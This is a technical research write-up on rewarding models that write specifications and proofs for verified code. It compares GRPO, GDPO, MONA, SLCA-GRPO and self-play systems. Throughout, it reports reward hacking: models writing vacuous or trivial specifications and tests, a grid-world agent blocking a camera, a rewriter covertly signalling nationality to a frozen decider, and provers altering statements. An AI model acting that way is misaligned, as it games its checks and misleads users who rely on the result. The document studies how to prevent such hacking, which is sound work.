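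For example, in a group of four rollouts, two might use a weak specification with a quality of 0.25 and verify, while the other two use a strong specification with a quality of 0.75 and fail to verify.

| What the trainer separates | Tokens affected | Weak rollouts | Strong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only, then adds them | All | +1 | −1 |
| Scores and normalisation, then adds them | All | 0 | 0 |
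| Scores, normalisation and credit | Specification | −1 | +1 |
| Scores, normalisation and credit | Proof | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the summed rewards are 1.25 for each weak rollout and 0.75 for each strong one, so GRPO makes the weak specification more likely. In the second row, the normalised quality scores are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and the normalised proof scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so they cancel. With separate credit, the advantage for the specification tokens depends only on quality. The proof tokens get zero advantage in this group because both proofs of each specification had the same outcome.

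The second row is the rule in GDPO, which Liu and colleagues designed for a different problem. When GRPO adds several rewards before normalising them, it can give the same advantages to different groups of rollouts. For example, with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 lead to the same pair of advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the second gap is twice as large. GDPO preserves this difference by normalising each reward before adding them. It then rescales the sums across the whole training batch, which leaves the zeros in the table unchanged.

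GDPO weakens the push toward easy specifications in some groups. In the group of eight, it would change the average advantage of the strong specification's tokens from −0.38 to about +0.23 (before the final rescaling). If a group contains only two different specifications and the two rewards have equal weight, GDPO can never favour the worse one on average, because the better specification has the higher quality score in every rollout and proof success can at most cancel the effect of that score.

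The protection disappears with three or more specifications. For example, suppose four rollouts for `Max` contain a vacuous specification and one of quality 0.75, which both verify, and two copies of the complete specification, which both fail. GDPO gives them advantages of −0.68, +1.15, −0.24 and −0.24, so the complete specification becomes less likely. This happens because the vacuous specification widens the spread of quality scores. Normalisation then makes the difference between 0.75 and 1 small, while the difference in proof success remains large. With specification-only credit, the advantages would be −1.68, +0.15, +0.76 and +0.76.

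Weighting quality more heavily does not solve this, because every token in a rollout still gets the same number. If quality counts twice as much as proof success in the four-rollout table, the strong rollouts get +1 and the weak ones −1. Those values are right for the specifications but wrong for the proofs, since the update now reinforces two failed proofs and discourages two successful ones.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that GDPO still combines the rewards before the update, so they continue to compete. In its tests on science questions with rewards for accuracy and format, GDPO scored higher overall than GRPO with summed rewards for one model (45.0 against 41.4), nearly the same for another (63.3 against 63.2) and slightly lower for a third (68.0 against 68.7).

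### MONA: the same rewards with and without shared credit

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the closest controlled experiment on separate credit. It trained a language model to write unit tests and then code. The tests stand in for specifications, although ten tests constrain a program on at most ten inputs. The trainer checked the code by running it, so the experiment involved no proofs or verifier. But it has the same structure, because the model writes the standard that its later work has to meet.

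MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training objective for an action a_i taken in state s_i includes all the rewards that follow:

r(s_i, a_i) + E[r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …].

(The full version may discount later rewards.) MONA drops the later rewards and instead maximises

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i),

where r_I is the immediate reward for the step and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the step actually led to. For a model that writes a specification and then a proof, the specification is the first action and q(S) takes the place of r_I + r_A. The proof is the second action, with V as its reward.

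Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the resulting incentives. An agent has a *control incentive* on a quantity if it could increase the objective by controlling it directly. In a causal diagram, this is true exactly when a path leads from the action through the quantity to a reward that counts in the objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from an action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. Under MONA, later rewards do not count in the objective for the current action. The action still affects later states, but no path through them ends in a reward that counts. The agent therefore has a control incentive only on the current state and the two current rewards, r_I and r_A.

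In the experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model was given a short Python problem and wrote ten tests. It was then given the problem and its own tests, and wrote the solution. A fixed copy of the same model scored each test: 1 if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. The score did not depend on whether the tests covered the problem. The code reward was the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, with a penalty for length. The code reward had ten times the weight of the test reward in the total.

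Both training methods used these rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning let the code reward affect the tests, while MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and checked the code against high-quality tests that the model never saw. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a higher reward during training than MONA, but its programs did worse on the hidden tests.

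In the transcripts, both models wrote better code after 300 to 400 training steps, but the ordinary model's tests were already narrower. For a task about capitalising the first and last letter of each word in a string, its test inputs were all single words or the empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary model usually wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test required that `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` stay `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`, and the solution was `return A`, which returns its input unchanged. Later in training, the ordinary model settled on solutions that returned a constant.

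That sorting test is much like a weak specification, because every correct program passes it but so do many incorrect ones. The judge also gave it the full score, so giving the test reward more weight would probably not have prevented the problem.

For the same reason, the experiment supports a narrower claim than its headline result suggests. The judge gave varied tests no higher score than repetitive ones, so MONA removed the reward for poor coverage without adding one for good coverage. The model's tests were usually correct but somewhat narrow at the start of training, and under MONA they did not shrink to a single trivial case. Models that write Dafny specifications can also start out weak. Before reinforcement learning, most specifications from Yan and colleagues' models failed to match the reference. Decoupled credit would keep proof reward from making these models worse, but any improvement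 would have to come from the specification reward.

A simpler experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows that a good first-step reward can help an agent unlearn an exploit. In a small grid world, an agent earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole, but should push only one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera first. They took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA, using an approval reward derived from the intended behaviour. It unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. This suggests that decoupled credit could also repair a specification writer that has already learned to write weak specifications, provided the reward clearly favours strong ones.

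The prompts in the coding experiment limit how far the result generalises. Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a "bad programmer" whose task was to write an "incorrect solution", because Gemini already had so much training on similar problems that reinforcement learning would not otherwise have improved it. Without the prompt, ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the model to write trivial tests, while MONA avoided this but taught it nothing new. Some of MONA's improvement may therefore consist of the model learning to ignore an instruction to perform badly. Farquhar and colleagues also think the prompt subtly changed what the models explored during training.

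### Segment-specific advantages in tool use

MONA cuts each episode into separate steps before the update. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the episode whole and assigns different advantages to different tokens, which is closer to the formulas above. The model answers questions by calling software tools, such as an order database, and then summarising the results. The tool calls have their own reward, based mainly on how well they match reference calls, and a language model judges the summary.

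With a shared advantage, a good summary can compensate for bad tool use. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, a user asks where an order is. The model requests the order's full history instead of its status, but the history happens to include the delivery time, so the summary is correct. GRPO may then reinforce the wrong call. Zhan and colleagues show that this happens whenever the summary's raw reward is further above the group average than the tool call's is below it. In verified code, the proof reward tends to outweigh the quality reward because it is all or nothing. In the four-rollout example, proof success has a standard deviation of 0.5 and quality only 0.25, so proof success determines the sign of the shared advantage.

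SLCA-GRPO normalises the two rewards separately across the group and applies each only to its own tokens, so the tool tokens' part of the update does not depend on the summary reward. For comparison, Zhan and colleagues trained the same models with the same data and rewards but a single shared advantage. The table shows the gain from separate advantages in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Toucan contains tasks like those in training, BFCL tests function calls with unfamiliar tools, and τ²-Bench simulates conversations with customers.

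| Model | Toucan | BFCL | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | +2.35 | +0.40 | +1.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | +2.53 | +1.36 | +9.15 |
| Qwen3, 8B | +2.05 | +3.35 | +10.03 |

The largest gains are on τ²-Bench, where the 7B model's success rate rose from 31.9% to 41.0%. This comparison changes both the normalisation and the credit assignment, so decoupled normalisation, as in GDPO, could account for part of the gain. In a control by Zhan and colleagues that separated the two changes, keeping the summary reward away from the tool tokens accounted for 5.51 points on τ²-Bench.

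These results show that segment-level credit is practical and can improve performance. They provide less evidence about a model that weakens the standard it is judged by, because the tool calls did not determine how the judge scored the summary. The tool-call reward was also unusually informative, since it compared each call with a reference in detail. Zhan and colleagues state that their method assumes such a reward. A specification reward based on a dozen tests gives the model less to learn from.

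SLCA-GRPO compares summaries across the whole group, even when different tool calls led to different information. This is the same mismatch as comparing proofs of different specifications. Zhan and colleagues accept it because dividing the group further would leave too few rollouts to compare. For example, with 16 rollouts and three calls with two possible outcomes apiece, each history would have only two rollouts on average. A trainer for verified code can avoid the problem by sampling several proofs for each frozen specification.

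The method also handles missing segments. If the model skips a tool call that it needed, there are no tool tokens to penalise, so Zhan and colleagues penalise the summary tokens instead. When they switched off all other training on the summary, the model skipped required calls in 0.5% of cases with this penalty and 14.2% without it.

A specification writer has an even easier version of this escape. A Dafny method with no `ensures` lines has a vacuous specification, but there would be no specification tokens for a low score to penalize. More generally, a model omits a clause by starting the method body instead of writing another `ensures` line. The token that ends the specification should therefore count as part of it, so that a low score for stopping too early makes the model less likely to stop there.

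### When the specification reward is wrong

Separate credit does not correct mistakes in the specification reward itself. Under the MONA theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence its current reward, and Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does not help when the agent can exploit the reward in a single step. An example from verified code is the AUXSPEC model that learned to restate its visible test cases without any proof reward.

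Decoupling can also hide such a failure. Suppose the trainer uses only negative tests, so that `ensures false` gets a perfect score. Joint credit at least withholds the proof reward from this specification, but decoupled credit gives its tokens the highest advantage in the group. Its proofs all fail and get the same reward, so the proof tokens have an advantage of zero, and nothing in the update discourages the model from writing the specification again. A team can watch for this by tracking the share of specifications for which no proof succeeds, as long as it uses the figure to choose which specifications to inspect and not as a reward.

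### What the model no longer learns about provability

With joint credit, the model learns which specifications it can prove, and some of that knowledge is useful. For example, it could learn which of Zeng and colleagues' two equivalent preconditions about `queries` is worded in a way that Dafny can use, and prefer that one. With decoupled credit, both wordings get the same quality score, so the reward for the specification tokens favours neither.

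Decoupled training would lower the share of files that verify. If it moved the model entirely from the weak specification in the earlier illustration to the strong one, the verification rate would fall from 95% to 30% until the model became better at proving. Farquhar and colleagues accept the same trade-off, and note that MONA will achieve less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning almost by definition.

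MONA allows the overseer to supply some of the missing foresight through r_A. For specifications, the overseer could forecast, before the model attempts a proof, whether it will find one. But rewarding the forecast creates the same problem as rewarding the real result. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with a perfect forecast of later rewards, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the full sum of rewards. A perfect forecast of proof success would therefore add λp(S) back to the specification's reward and restore the incentive to weaken the specification.

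A better compromise may be to reward provability only when comparing specifications that mean the same thing. The choice between the two `queries` preconditions would then depend on which one Dafny can use, while a weaker specification would gain nothing from being easier to prove. However, it is hard to decide which specifications are equivalent, and a prover may time out on the comparison. Checking that two specifications score equally on a set of tests is easy, but one could still be weaker on inputs that the tests miss.

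### Proof training through shared weights

The specification and the proof come from the same weights, so an update to the proof tokens can still change how the model writes specifications. If g_proof is the proof part of the update and η is the step size, the log-probability of a specification S changes by approximately

η ∇log π(S) · g_proof.

This is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular, and the method does not guarantee that they are. Zhan and colleagues note the same limitation and claim only that their separation holds within each update.

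In their experiments, the tool and summary gradients overlapped little. In the 3B model, the cosine similarity between them, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical in direction, stayed between −0.03 and 0.08 throughout training. In the run that switched off training on the summary but kept the penalty for skipped calls, the 7B model's tool-call score was 0.875, compared with 0.877 with the summary reward on. This difference is well within the variation between runs. Training on the summary therefore had little visible effect on the tool calls, although the tool reward was active in both runs and may have corrected any drift.

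Specifications and proofs probably overlap more than tool calls and summaries do. In the `Max` example, the last invariant is the last `ensures` clause with `i` in place of `a.Length`. If a proof containing that invariant fails while others succeed, the update makes the invariant less likely, and may also make the similar `ensures` clause less likely. Successful proofs would have the opposite effect.

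This influence is a side effect, since the model earns nothing for writing a specification that is easier to prove. Comparing proofs within one specification also limits it, because an easy specification whose proofs all succeed produces no proof update and so cannot push the model toward similar ones. The drift could still go in either direction, and a trainer can measure it by training the model only on proofs of fixed specifications while scoring the specifications it writes for other prompts. If their average quality falls, the proof updates are responsible, because the specification tokens receive no reward.

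## Do two separate policies remove the incentive?

Two separate policies remove the incentive only if the specification writer's reward does not depend on whether the prover succeeds. If a successful proof still earns the writer a reward, the writer learns to prefer specifications that are easy to prove, just as a single model would. Separate weights do prevent training on proofs from changing how the writer produces specifications, and they remove the need to label tokens.

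If the writer's reward is q(S) + λV, its average update is the same as under joint credit, except that the proof probability p(S) comes from another model. A single model that does both jobs can also have decoupled credit. The number of models is therefore a separate choice from the writer's reward, and the incentive depends on the reward.

### Four rewards for the writer

A trainer could reward the writer for quality measured without the prover, for the prover's success, for the prover's failure, or for a success rate close to some target. The table compares these rewards for five specifications of one program. All the numbers are invented, and those for the weak and strong specifications are the same as before. The awkward specification means the same as the weak one, but its wording is harder for the verifier to use, as with Zeng and colleagues' precondition about `queries`. The last column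 is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is highest when half of the proofs succeed.

| Specification | Proof probability | Quality | Success | Failure | Near 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Weak and awkward | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| False | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

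The writer learns to produce vacuous specifications if it is rewarded when the prover succeeds, and false ones, which no prover can prove, if it is rewarded when the prover fails. Rewarding a target success rate avoids both extremes, but it can't distinguish the strong specification from the awkward one because it measures only difficulty. Only the quality score ranks the strong specification first, provided the score is sound.

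With a target, whether the writer is pushed toward weaker or stronger specifications also depends on the prover. If the prover could prove the strong specification only 5% of the time, the strong and weak specifications would both earn 0.10, and the writer would earn the most from a specification of intermediate strength. The writer would therefore learn to write weaker specifications for a poor prover and harder ones as the prover improved.

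Many systems reward failure but pay nothing if every proof fails. *CompassPlay* (2026), on models that set problems for other models, gives the usual form as 1 − s for 0 < s < 1, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. This is really a target in disguise. With n attempts, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 16, the average reward peaks at 0.78, when the proof probability is about 0.17. A specification that the prover can prove only 1% of the time earns 0.14 on average, because all 16 attempts usually fail. The writer therefore still has an incentive to avoid the specifications that are hardest to prove.

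Most of these systems use the writer only to produce practice problems, so rewarding difficulty makes sense. In verified code, the user receives the specification along with the code, and the specification's difficulty doesn't guarantee that it matches what the user wanted.

### Unit tests: opposed rewards and ground truth

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests that the code will fail. Both start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model. For each problem, the code model writes eight solutions, and the test model reads a solution and writes five tests aimed at it. The trainer first runs the tests on a trusted solution, discards those that crash or repeat others, and corrects any wrong expected outputs.

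The code model's reward is the share of tests that its code passes. The test model's reward is

α · (share of tests that are valid) + (1 − α) · (share of tests that the code fails),

with α = 0.5 in the main runs. For a test to be valid, the model has to predict the right output itself. Once a problem has a stored list of tests that earlier solutions failed, the code model must pass those too, and the second term measures how much harder the new tests are than the stored ones.

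Wang and colleagues used two models to prevent what they call self-collusion. They argue that a single model able to read its own code would write trivial tests, because the reward for passing them would outweigh the penalty for weak testing. This argument holds only if the reward for the code also reinforces the tests. If the trainer applied only the test reward to the test tokens, the reward for passing code could not offset the penalty for a weak test, even in a single model.

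The experiments do not measure self-collusion directly. In the single-model baseline, the model could not see the code when it wrote tests, to prevent collusion. The table gives the code's average accuracy, in percent, on three benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | Human-written tests | One model, code hidden from the tester | Two models, code visible to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
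| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

The two-model system did best at every size, but it beat the single model by at most 1.5 points. At 1.5B, Wang and colleagues also trained two models with the code hidden from the tester. Their accuracy was 55.00%, slightly below the single model's 55.88%. This suggests that the gain came from letting the tester read the code, and that separate weights contributed little by themselves.

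Changing α shows what the test model learns from each part of its reward. With α = 1, the trainer rewards only valid tests, so the reward does not depend on the code model. The test model still drifted to trivial tests, probably because the right output is easier to predict for a simple input. It had separate weights and decoupled credit here, but its quality score did not measure how much a test ruled out. With α = 0, the trainer rewards only failures, and training became unstable. A combined measure of test accuracy and bug detection fell from 7.14 to 3.94.

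The opposed reward relies on the fact that code that fails a correct test has a bug. A prover, however, may fail on a true specification only because the proof is difficult, even though the program is fine. A specification writer rewarded for the prover's failures could therefore earn more reward by wording specifications awkwardly. Positive tests would exclude many false specifications, but they would not detect awkward wording.

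CURE, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, uses one model to write both solutions and unit tests. Each problem comes with ground-truth tests, and a solution's reward is the number of these tests it passes, so the model can't raise this reward by writing easy tests. The trainer then updates the model separately on its solutions and its tests, each with its own reward.

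The reward for a generated test depends on how well it separates right solutions from wrong ones, as judged by the ground-truth tests:

- If every right solution passes, the reward is the number of wrong solutions that fail.
- If any right solution fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong solutions that pass.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions, four right and four wrong. A test earns 3 if all the right solutions pass it and three of the wrong ones fail. A trivial test that every solution passes earns 0, and so does an impossible test that every solution fails. A test earns −2 if one right solution fails it and two wrong ones pass.

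This is close to scoring a specification with positive and negative tests, except that the wrong outputs come from the model's own mistakes. The number of wrong solutions still affects the size of the reward, and if all eight solutions are right, every test earns 0. But the model does not earn more for a test just because its code passes. Training improved the code accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models by 5.3%. CURE shows that a shared model can train on both tasks with separate rewards, but it has no matching run with joint credit to show how much the separation helped.

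### Lean theorems: paying for difficulty

In *GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), one model writes mathematical theorems and another proves them in Lean. The writer combines two existing problems into a harder one in ordinary language, and a third model translates the result into Lean. The prover then makes 16 attempts. If p is the share that succeed and m is the share in which the prover changes the statement, the writer's reward is

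(1 − p)(1 − m),

or 0 if every attempt fails. A theorem with p = 0.25 and m = 0.2, for example, earns 0.60. The prover's reward for a proof is half as large if it altered the statement.

The writer learned to produce harder theorems, and the prover improved with them. After training, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 80.33% of MiniF2F, a collection of competition-level problems, with up to 32 attempts per problem. It had solved 77.87% before training, and it solved 77.46% after ordinary GRPO on existing problems. But these theorems do not have to describe a particular program or match a user's request, so the result does not show that a difficulty reward would produce good specifications.

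Even with two policies, the prover can make its own task easier by changing the statement. The factor 1 − m addresses this weakness. When *GAR* removed the penalties from both models, the share of theorems that the prover altered in at least one attempt rose from 43% to 74% over four steps. With the penalties, it stayed below 40%. *GAR* avoids a strict ban on the grounds that it might suppress useful self-correction. Freezing the statement would prevent these changes from earning any reward while still letting the prover correct its proof.

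In the Lean system described in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the writer earns a reward for theorems on which the prover can make progress, but a third role, the guide, must also judge the theorems to be high quality. Without the guide, the writer collapsed into producing degenerate theorems that did not help the prover. The same happened when the writer was no longer given the unsolved problems that the prover was meant to work toward.

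*CompassPlay* based the writer's reward on an estimate of how much a new theorem would help the prover, instead of on the theorem's difficulty. The writer was given a theorem the prover had already solved and got a higher reward if training on the new theorem would change the prover in much the same direction as training on the old one. The easiest way to get a high reward was to copy the old theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies, many with only the names changed. With an ordinary difficulty reward, the share fell below 1% by iteration 40. Lowering the reward for similar wording reduced the copying. The writer and prover had separate weights throughout, so the copying came from the reward.

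### Verified Rust: a proposer without a reward

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these systems to the setting of interest because it uses verified code. A proposer writes specifications in Verus, and a solver writes the Rust programs and proofs. But no reward changes the proposer's weights. The system updates the proposer only by changing the examples in its prompt.

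The solver makes ten attempts at each specification, and the share that verify determines its label:

- easy: at least 80%
- medium: from 20% to just under 80%
- hard: above 0% but below 20%
- impossible: 0%

The prompt contains 12 specifications, three from each of four levels, and asks for a new one at a given level. The system requests equal numbers at all levels, so a specification that the solver could not prove can still serve as an example. This prevents the proposer's examples from gradually filling up with easy ones.

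The difficulty labels gave the proposer only loose control over how hard its specifications were. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at specifications requested as easy, 45% for medium and 36% for hard, with large overlaps between the groups. Removing the labels lowered the solver's results by 5.6% on average, while keeping the same examples in every prompt lowered them by 10.6%.

The solver trains on at most one solution per specification, and only on solutions that verified, so its training data favours easy specifications. However, the loss covers only the program and proof, with the specification as input, so the solver does not learn to *write* specifications like the ones it proved. Wilf and colleagues report that after practising on generated specifications, the solver passed 25.3% of single attempts on a separate benchmark, MBPP-Verified, compared with 11.0% for a solver trained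 only on the starting problems.

These results show that the proposed specifications were useful practice, but they do not measure how strong the specifications were. A filter checks that the preconditions and postconditions are well formed, and `ensures true` would pass it. The experiment therefore supports a way of using prover results without rewarding the proposer for them, though it does not show that the proposer writes specifications a user could rely on.

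### A frozen prover still rewards easy specifications

An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues suggests that freezing the prover, so that it and the writer can't adapt to each other during training, would not be enough to stop them from cooperating. The experiment used a two-step task in which a model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text.

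With MONA and an independent judgement of the first step, the model did not learn to pass on the nationality. Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the model make the decision, and used the result instead of the independent judgement to reward the rewriting step. The model learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy's decisions changed accordingly. Reward hacking returned even though the model making the decisions was not being trained.

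A specification writer rewarded by a frozen prover would have a similar incentive, because the proof probability p(S) would be a fixed function and the writer could search for specifications on which it is high. In the earlier example with q + p as the reward, the strong specification earns a higher reward than the weak one only when its proof probability exceeds 0.45. If the prover is frozen with that probability at 0.30, the writer will always prefer the weak specification.

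A much better frozen prover would help with this pair. If it proved the weak specification 99% of the time and the strong one 95%, their rewards would be 1.24 and 1.70. But the incentive would reappear for any specifications that prover often failed to prove. EasyProver scores close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, yet in AEGIS it still proved edge-case statements far more often than explicit contracts.

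### The reward proposed for AEGIS

Ganguly and colleagues suggest using AEGIS to train its specification agent but have not tested this. The agent would be asked for a statement that should hold or one that should fail. It would earn a reward if the prover proved the first kind or refuted the second. An unresolved statement would provide no signal.

Matching the request is useful evidence that the agent understood the program. But for a true statement, the probability of a match is the probability that the prover finds a proof, so the agent could increase its reward by writing statements that are easy to settle. When asked for a false statement, it could claim that `Max` returns a number greater than every element, which almost any non-empty array refutes. A bound that fails only for the largest permitted input would be a more informative test of the prover, but it might remain unresolved.

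The effect depends on how the trainer handles "no signal". If it gives unresolved statements a score of 0, true edge-case statements still earn an average reward of 0.84 and true explicit contracts 0.31, as in the earlier calculation.

The trainer could instead leave unresolved statements out of the group. EasyProver refuted nothing in the published sample, so every resolved statement would have earned the same reward and GRPO would have given them all zero advantage. If some resolved statements didn't match the request, the ones that did would get a positive advantage. Edge-case statements would get it about 2.7 times as often as explicit contracts, because the prover resolves them that much more often, so leaving out unresolved statements would weaken the preference for easy ones but not remove it.

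A safer rule would use the prover only to detect false statements. A refutation would lower the score of a statement meant to be true, while a proof or an unresolved search would not change it. No sound prover can refute a true statement, so the agent would gain nothing by making a true statement easier to prove. It could still gain by making a false statement harder to refute. The trainer would also need a separate quality score to reward stronger statements.

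### How filtering the data restores joint credit

As the AEGIS proof rates illustrated earlier, fine-tuning the writer only on proved specifications brings the incentive back without any proof reward. If a team attempts one proof of each specification and keeps the pairs that verify, the average update for the specification tokens is proportional to

E[p(S) ∇log π(S)],

because a specification enters the data with probability p(S). This is joint credit with proof success as the only reward.

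With proof probabilities of 0.95 for weak specifications and 0.30 for strong ones, an even mix quickly becomes mostly weak. Of every 1,000 specifications, 475 weak ones and 150 strong ones survive the first round, so 76% of the remaining data is weak. If the writer learns to reproduce that mix and the prover stays the same, the weak share rises to 91% after the second round and 97% after the third. Each round multiplies the ratio of weak to strong specifications by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2.

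More proof attempts reduce the effect for these two specifications. If the team keeps a specification when any of eight proof attempts succeeds, nearly all of the weak ones and 94% of the strong ones survive. The weak share is then only 53% after two rounds. But a specification with a proof probability of 0.01 would survive only about 8% of the time, so filtering would still remove most of the hardest ones.

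The team can avoid this problem if it selects the writer's data by quality, as before, and uses the verified pairs only to train the prover, with the specification as input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* trains its solver this way. Picking the writer checkpoint with the highest verification rate would bring the problem back, because it also selects for specifications that are easy to prove.

### Checking whether the prover improved or the specifications got easier

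A rising verification rate could mean that the prover has improved, that the specifications have become easier, or both. To tell which, a team can save the writer and prover at the start of training and later compare them with the current versions. It samples specifications from the old and current writers for the same held-out tasks and freezes those specifications. Both provers then attempt every specification, with the same number of attempts and time limit. If one model does both jobs, its old and current checkpoints can serve as both the writers and the provers.

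In an illustrative case based on the filtering example, the old writer produces equal numbers of weak and strong specifications, while 91% of the new writer's specifications are weak. The old prover succeeds on 95% of the weak specifications and 30% of the strong ones. The new prover succeeds on 50% of the strong ones.

| | Old specifications | New specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Old prover | 62.5% | 89.1% |
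| New prover | 72.5% | 90.9% |

The training log would record only the rise from 62.5% to 90.9%, a gain of 28.4 points. On the old specifications (first column), the prover improved by 10 points. The old prover would have gained 26.6 points from the new specifications alone (first row). Most of the apparent progress therefore came from easier specifications. The new prover adds only 1.8 points in the second column because few strong specifications remain for it to prove.

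Specifications can become easier to prove without becoming weaker, because the writer may have stopped making false claims or learned wording that Dafny can use more readily. The team should therefore also compare the quality scores of the old and new specifications. If the new ones are easier to prove but score lower, the writer has probably weakened them.

*GAR* provides a partial example from Lean. It sampled 50 statements from each round of training and measured the share of correct proofs from the original prover and from the prover trained up to that round.

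| | First statements | Statements after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original prover | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Trained prover | Not reported | 21.8% |

Although the success rate fell from 29.2% to 21.8% during training, the trained prover did about 14 points better than the original prover on the later statements, which were much harder. Some of those statements may have been harder because they were false or badly translated, and the success rates alone cannot rule this out. The trained prover's success rate on the first statements is missing. It would show whether the prover also improved on those, or mainly on the kind that the writer had learned to produce.

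## What does staged or two-policy training cost?

Staged or two-policy training need not use more samples than joint training. The compute required depends mostly on how many proofs the trainer attempts for each specification. Successful decoupling can also waste proof attempts, because the writer produces stronger specifications, which are often harder to prove, and a group of attempts that all fail does nothing to improve the prover.

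### Counting samples

Suppose a training step covers 256 prompts. The table compares joint training with two plans that try several proofs of each frozen specification.

| Plan for each prompt | Specifications written | Proof attempts | Specifications the prover works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint: eight complete files | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Eight specifications, eight proofs of each | 2,048 | 16,384 | 2,048 |
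| Eight specifications, one frozen, eight proofs of it | 2,048 | 2,048 | 256 |

The second plan applies the earlier formulas for separate advantages to every specification, and it needs eight times as many proof attempts as joint training. The third plan needs no more proof attempts than joint training. The writer's training signal is unaffected, because its advantages depend only on the eight quality scores, which need no proof. However, the prover sees only 256 different specifications per step instead of 2,048.

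Under the third plan, the trainer has to choose the frozen specification without running the prover. Attempting one proof of each candidate first would double the number of attempts, and keeping the candidates that pass would fill the prover's training data with easy statements. A random choice gives the prover a fair sample of what the writer currently produces, while choosing the highest-scoring candidate trains it on the specifications most worth proving.

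A compromise is to attempt two proofs of each of the eight specifications, for 4,096 attempts in total. This keeps the variety of specifications, but the prover learns from a pair of attempts only when one succeeds and the other fails.

### Scoring, memory and waiting

Huang and colleagues report the compute and API fees for joint training, in which a quality score counts only after the file verifies. Their four runs took about 3,160 hours in total on RTX 4090 GPUs, ranging from 160 hours for the 0.5B model to 1,680 for the 7B model. Building 58,256 negative tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250 in API fees, or about five cents per program, and they could reuse the tests throughout training and evaluation.

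Scoring the outputs required far more resources than building the tests. Scoring, including the short calculation of advantages, took 47.8% of each training step. Within scoring, verification took 53.5% of Dafny's time and the negative tests took 28.0%. The negative tests therefore took at most about 13% of a step, roughly half as much as verification. Decoupling would increase their share, because the trainer would run them on every specification that compiles, whether or not the file verifies.

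These figures also allow a rough estimate of the compute the sampling plans would need. If all the compute for the 7B run grew in proportion to the number of proof attempts, trying eight proofs of every specification would raise it from 1,680 GPU-hours to about 13,400. The real figure would be lower, since the trainer would still generate and score each specification only once.

Language-model judges add a running cost. AUXSPEC calls its judges through an external service during training. Wang and colleagues report that three side experiments ended after four to nine steps when the budget for the judge service ran out.

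A second policy also increases memory use. At 16-bit precision, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes. Training the model takes around 112 gigabytes in a common setup, because the trainer also stores a gradient, a higher-precision copy and two running averages for every weight. Training two such models at once takes around 224 gigabytes, while adding a frozen prover to a single trained model takes only about 14 more, plus working memory for generation. Training the two models one after the other keeps memory use at around 112 gigabytes but takes longer.

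The prover's wait depends on how the trainer chooses the frozen specification. If the trainer chooses the highest-scoring one, proof search cannot start until all eight scores are ready. If it chooses at random from the specifications that pass the basic filter, the prover can start while scoring continues, because the writer's update needs the scores only at the end of the step.

Similar overlap can keep the verifier's running time from adding to the length of a training step. Ma and colleagues ran the verifier on finished outputs while the model was still generating others. In their runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, updating the model took just over half of each step and generation about a third, and shortening the verifier's time limit did not speed up the step.

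### Groups without a learning signal

A group of n proof attempts gives GRPO a signal only if the outcomes differ. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and all n succeed with probability pⁿ. Both can't happen at once, so the probability that the group has no signal is

(1 − p)ⁿ + pⁿ.

The table gives this probability for groups of three sizes.

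| Success rate p | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| 30% | 25% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 19% |

At a success rate of 5%, only about 86 of 256 groups of eight proof attempts provide a signal. Increasing the group size to 32 would raise that to about 206, but would take 8,192 attempts instead of 2,048.

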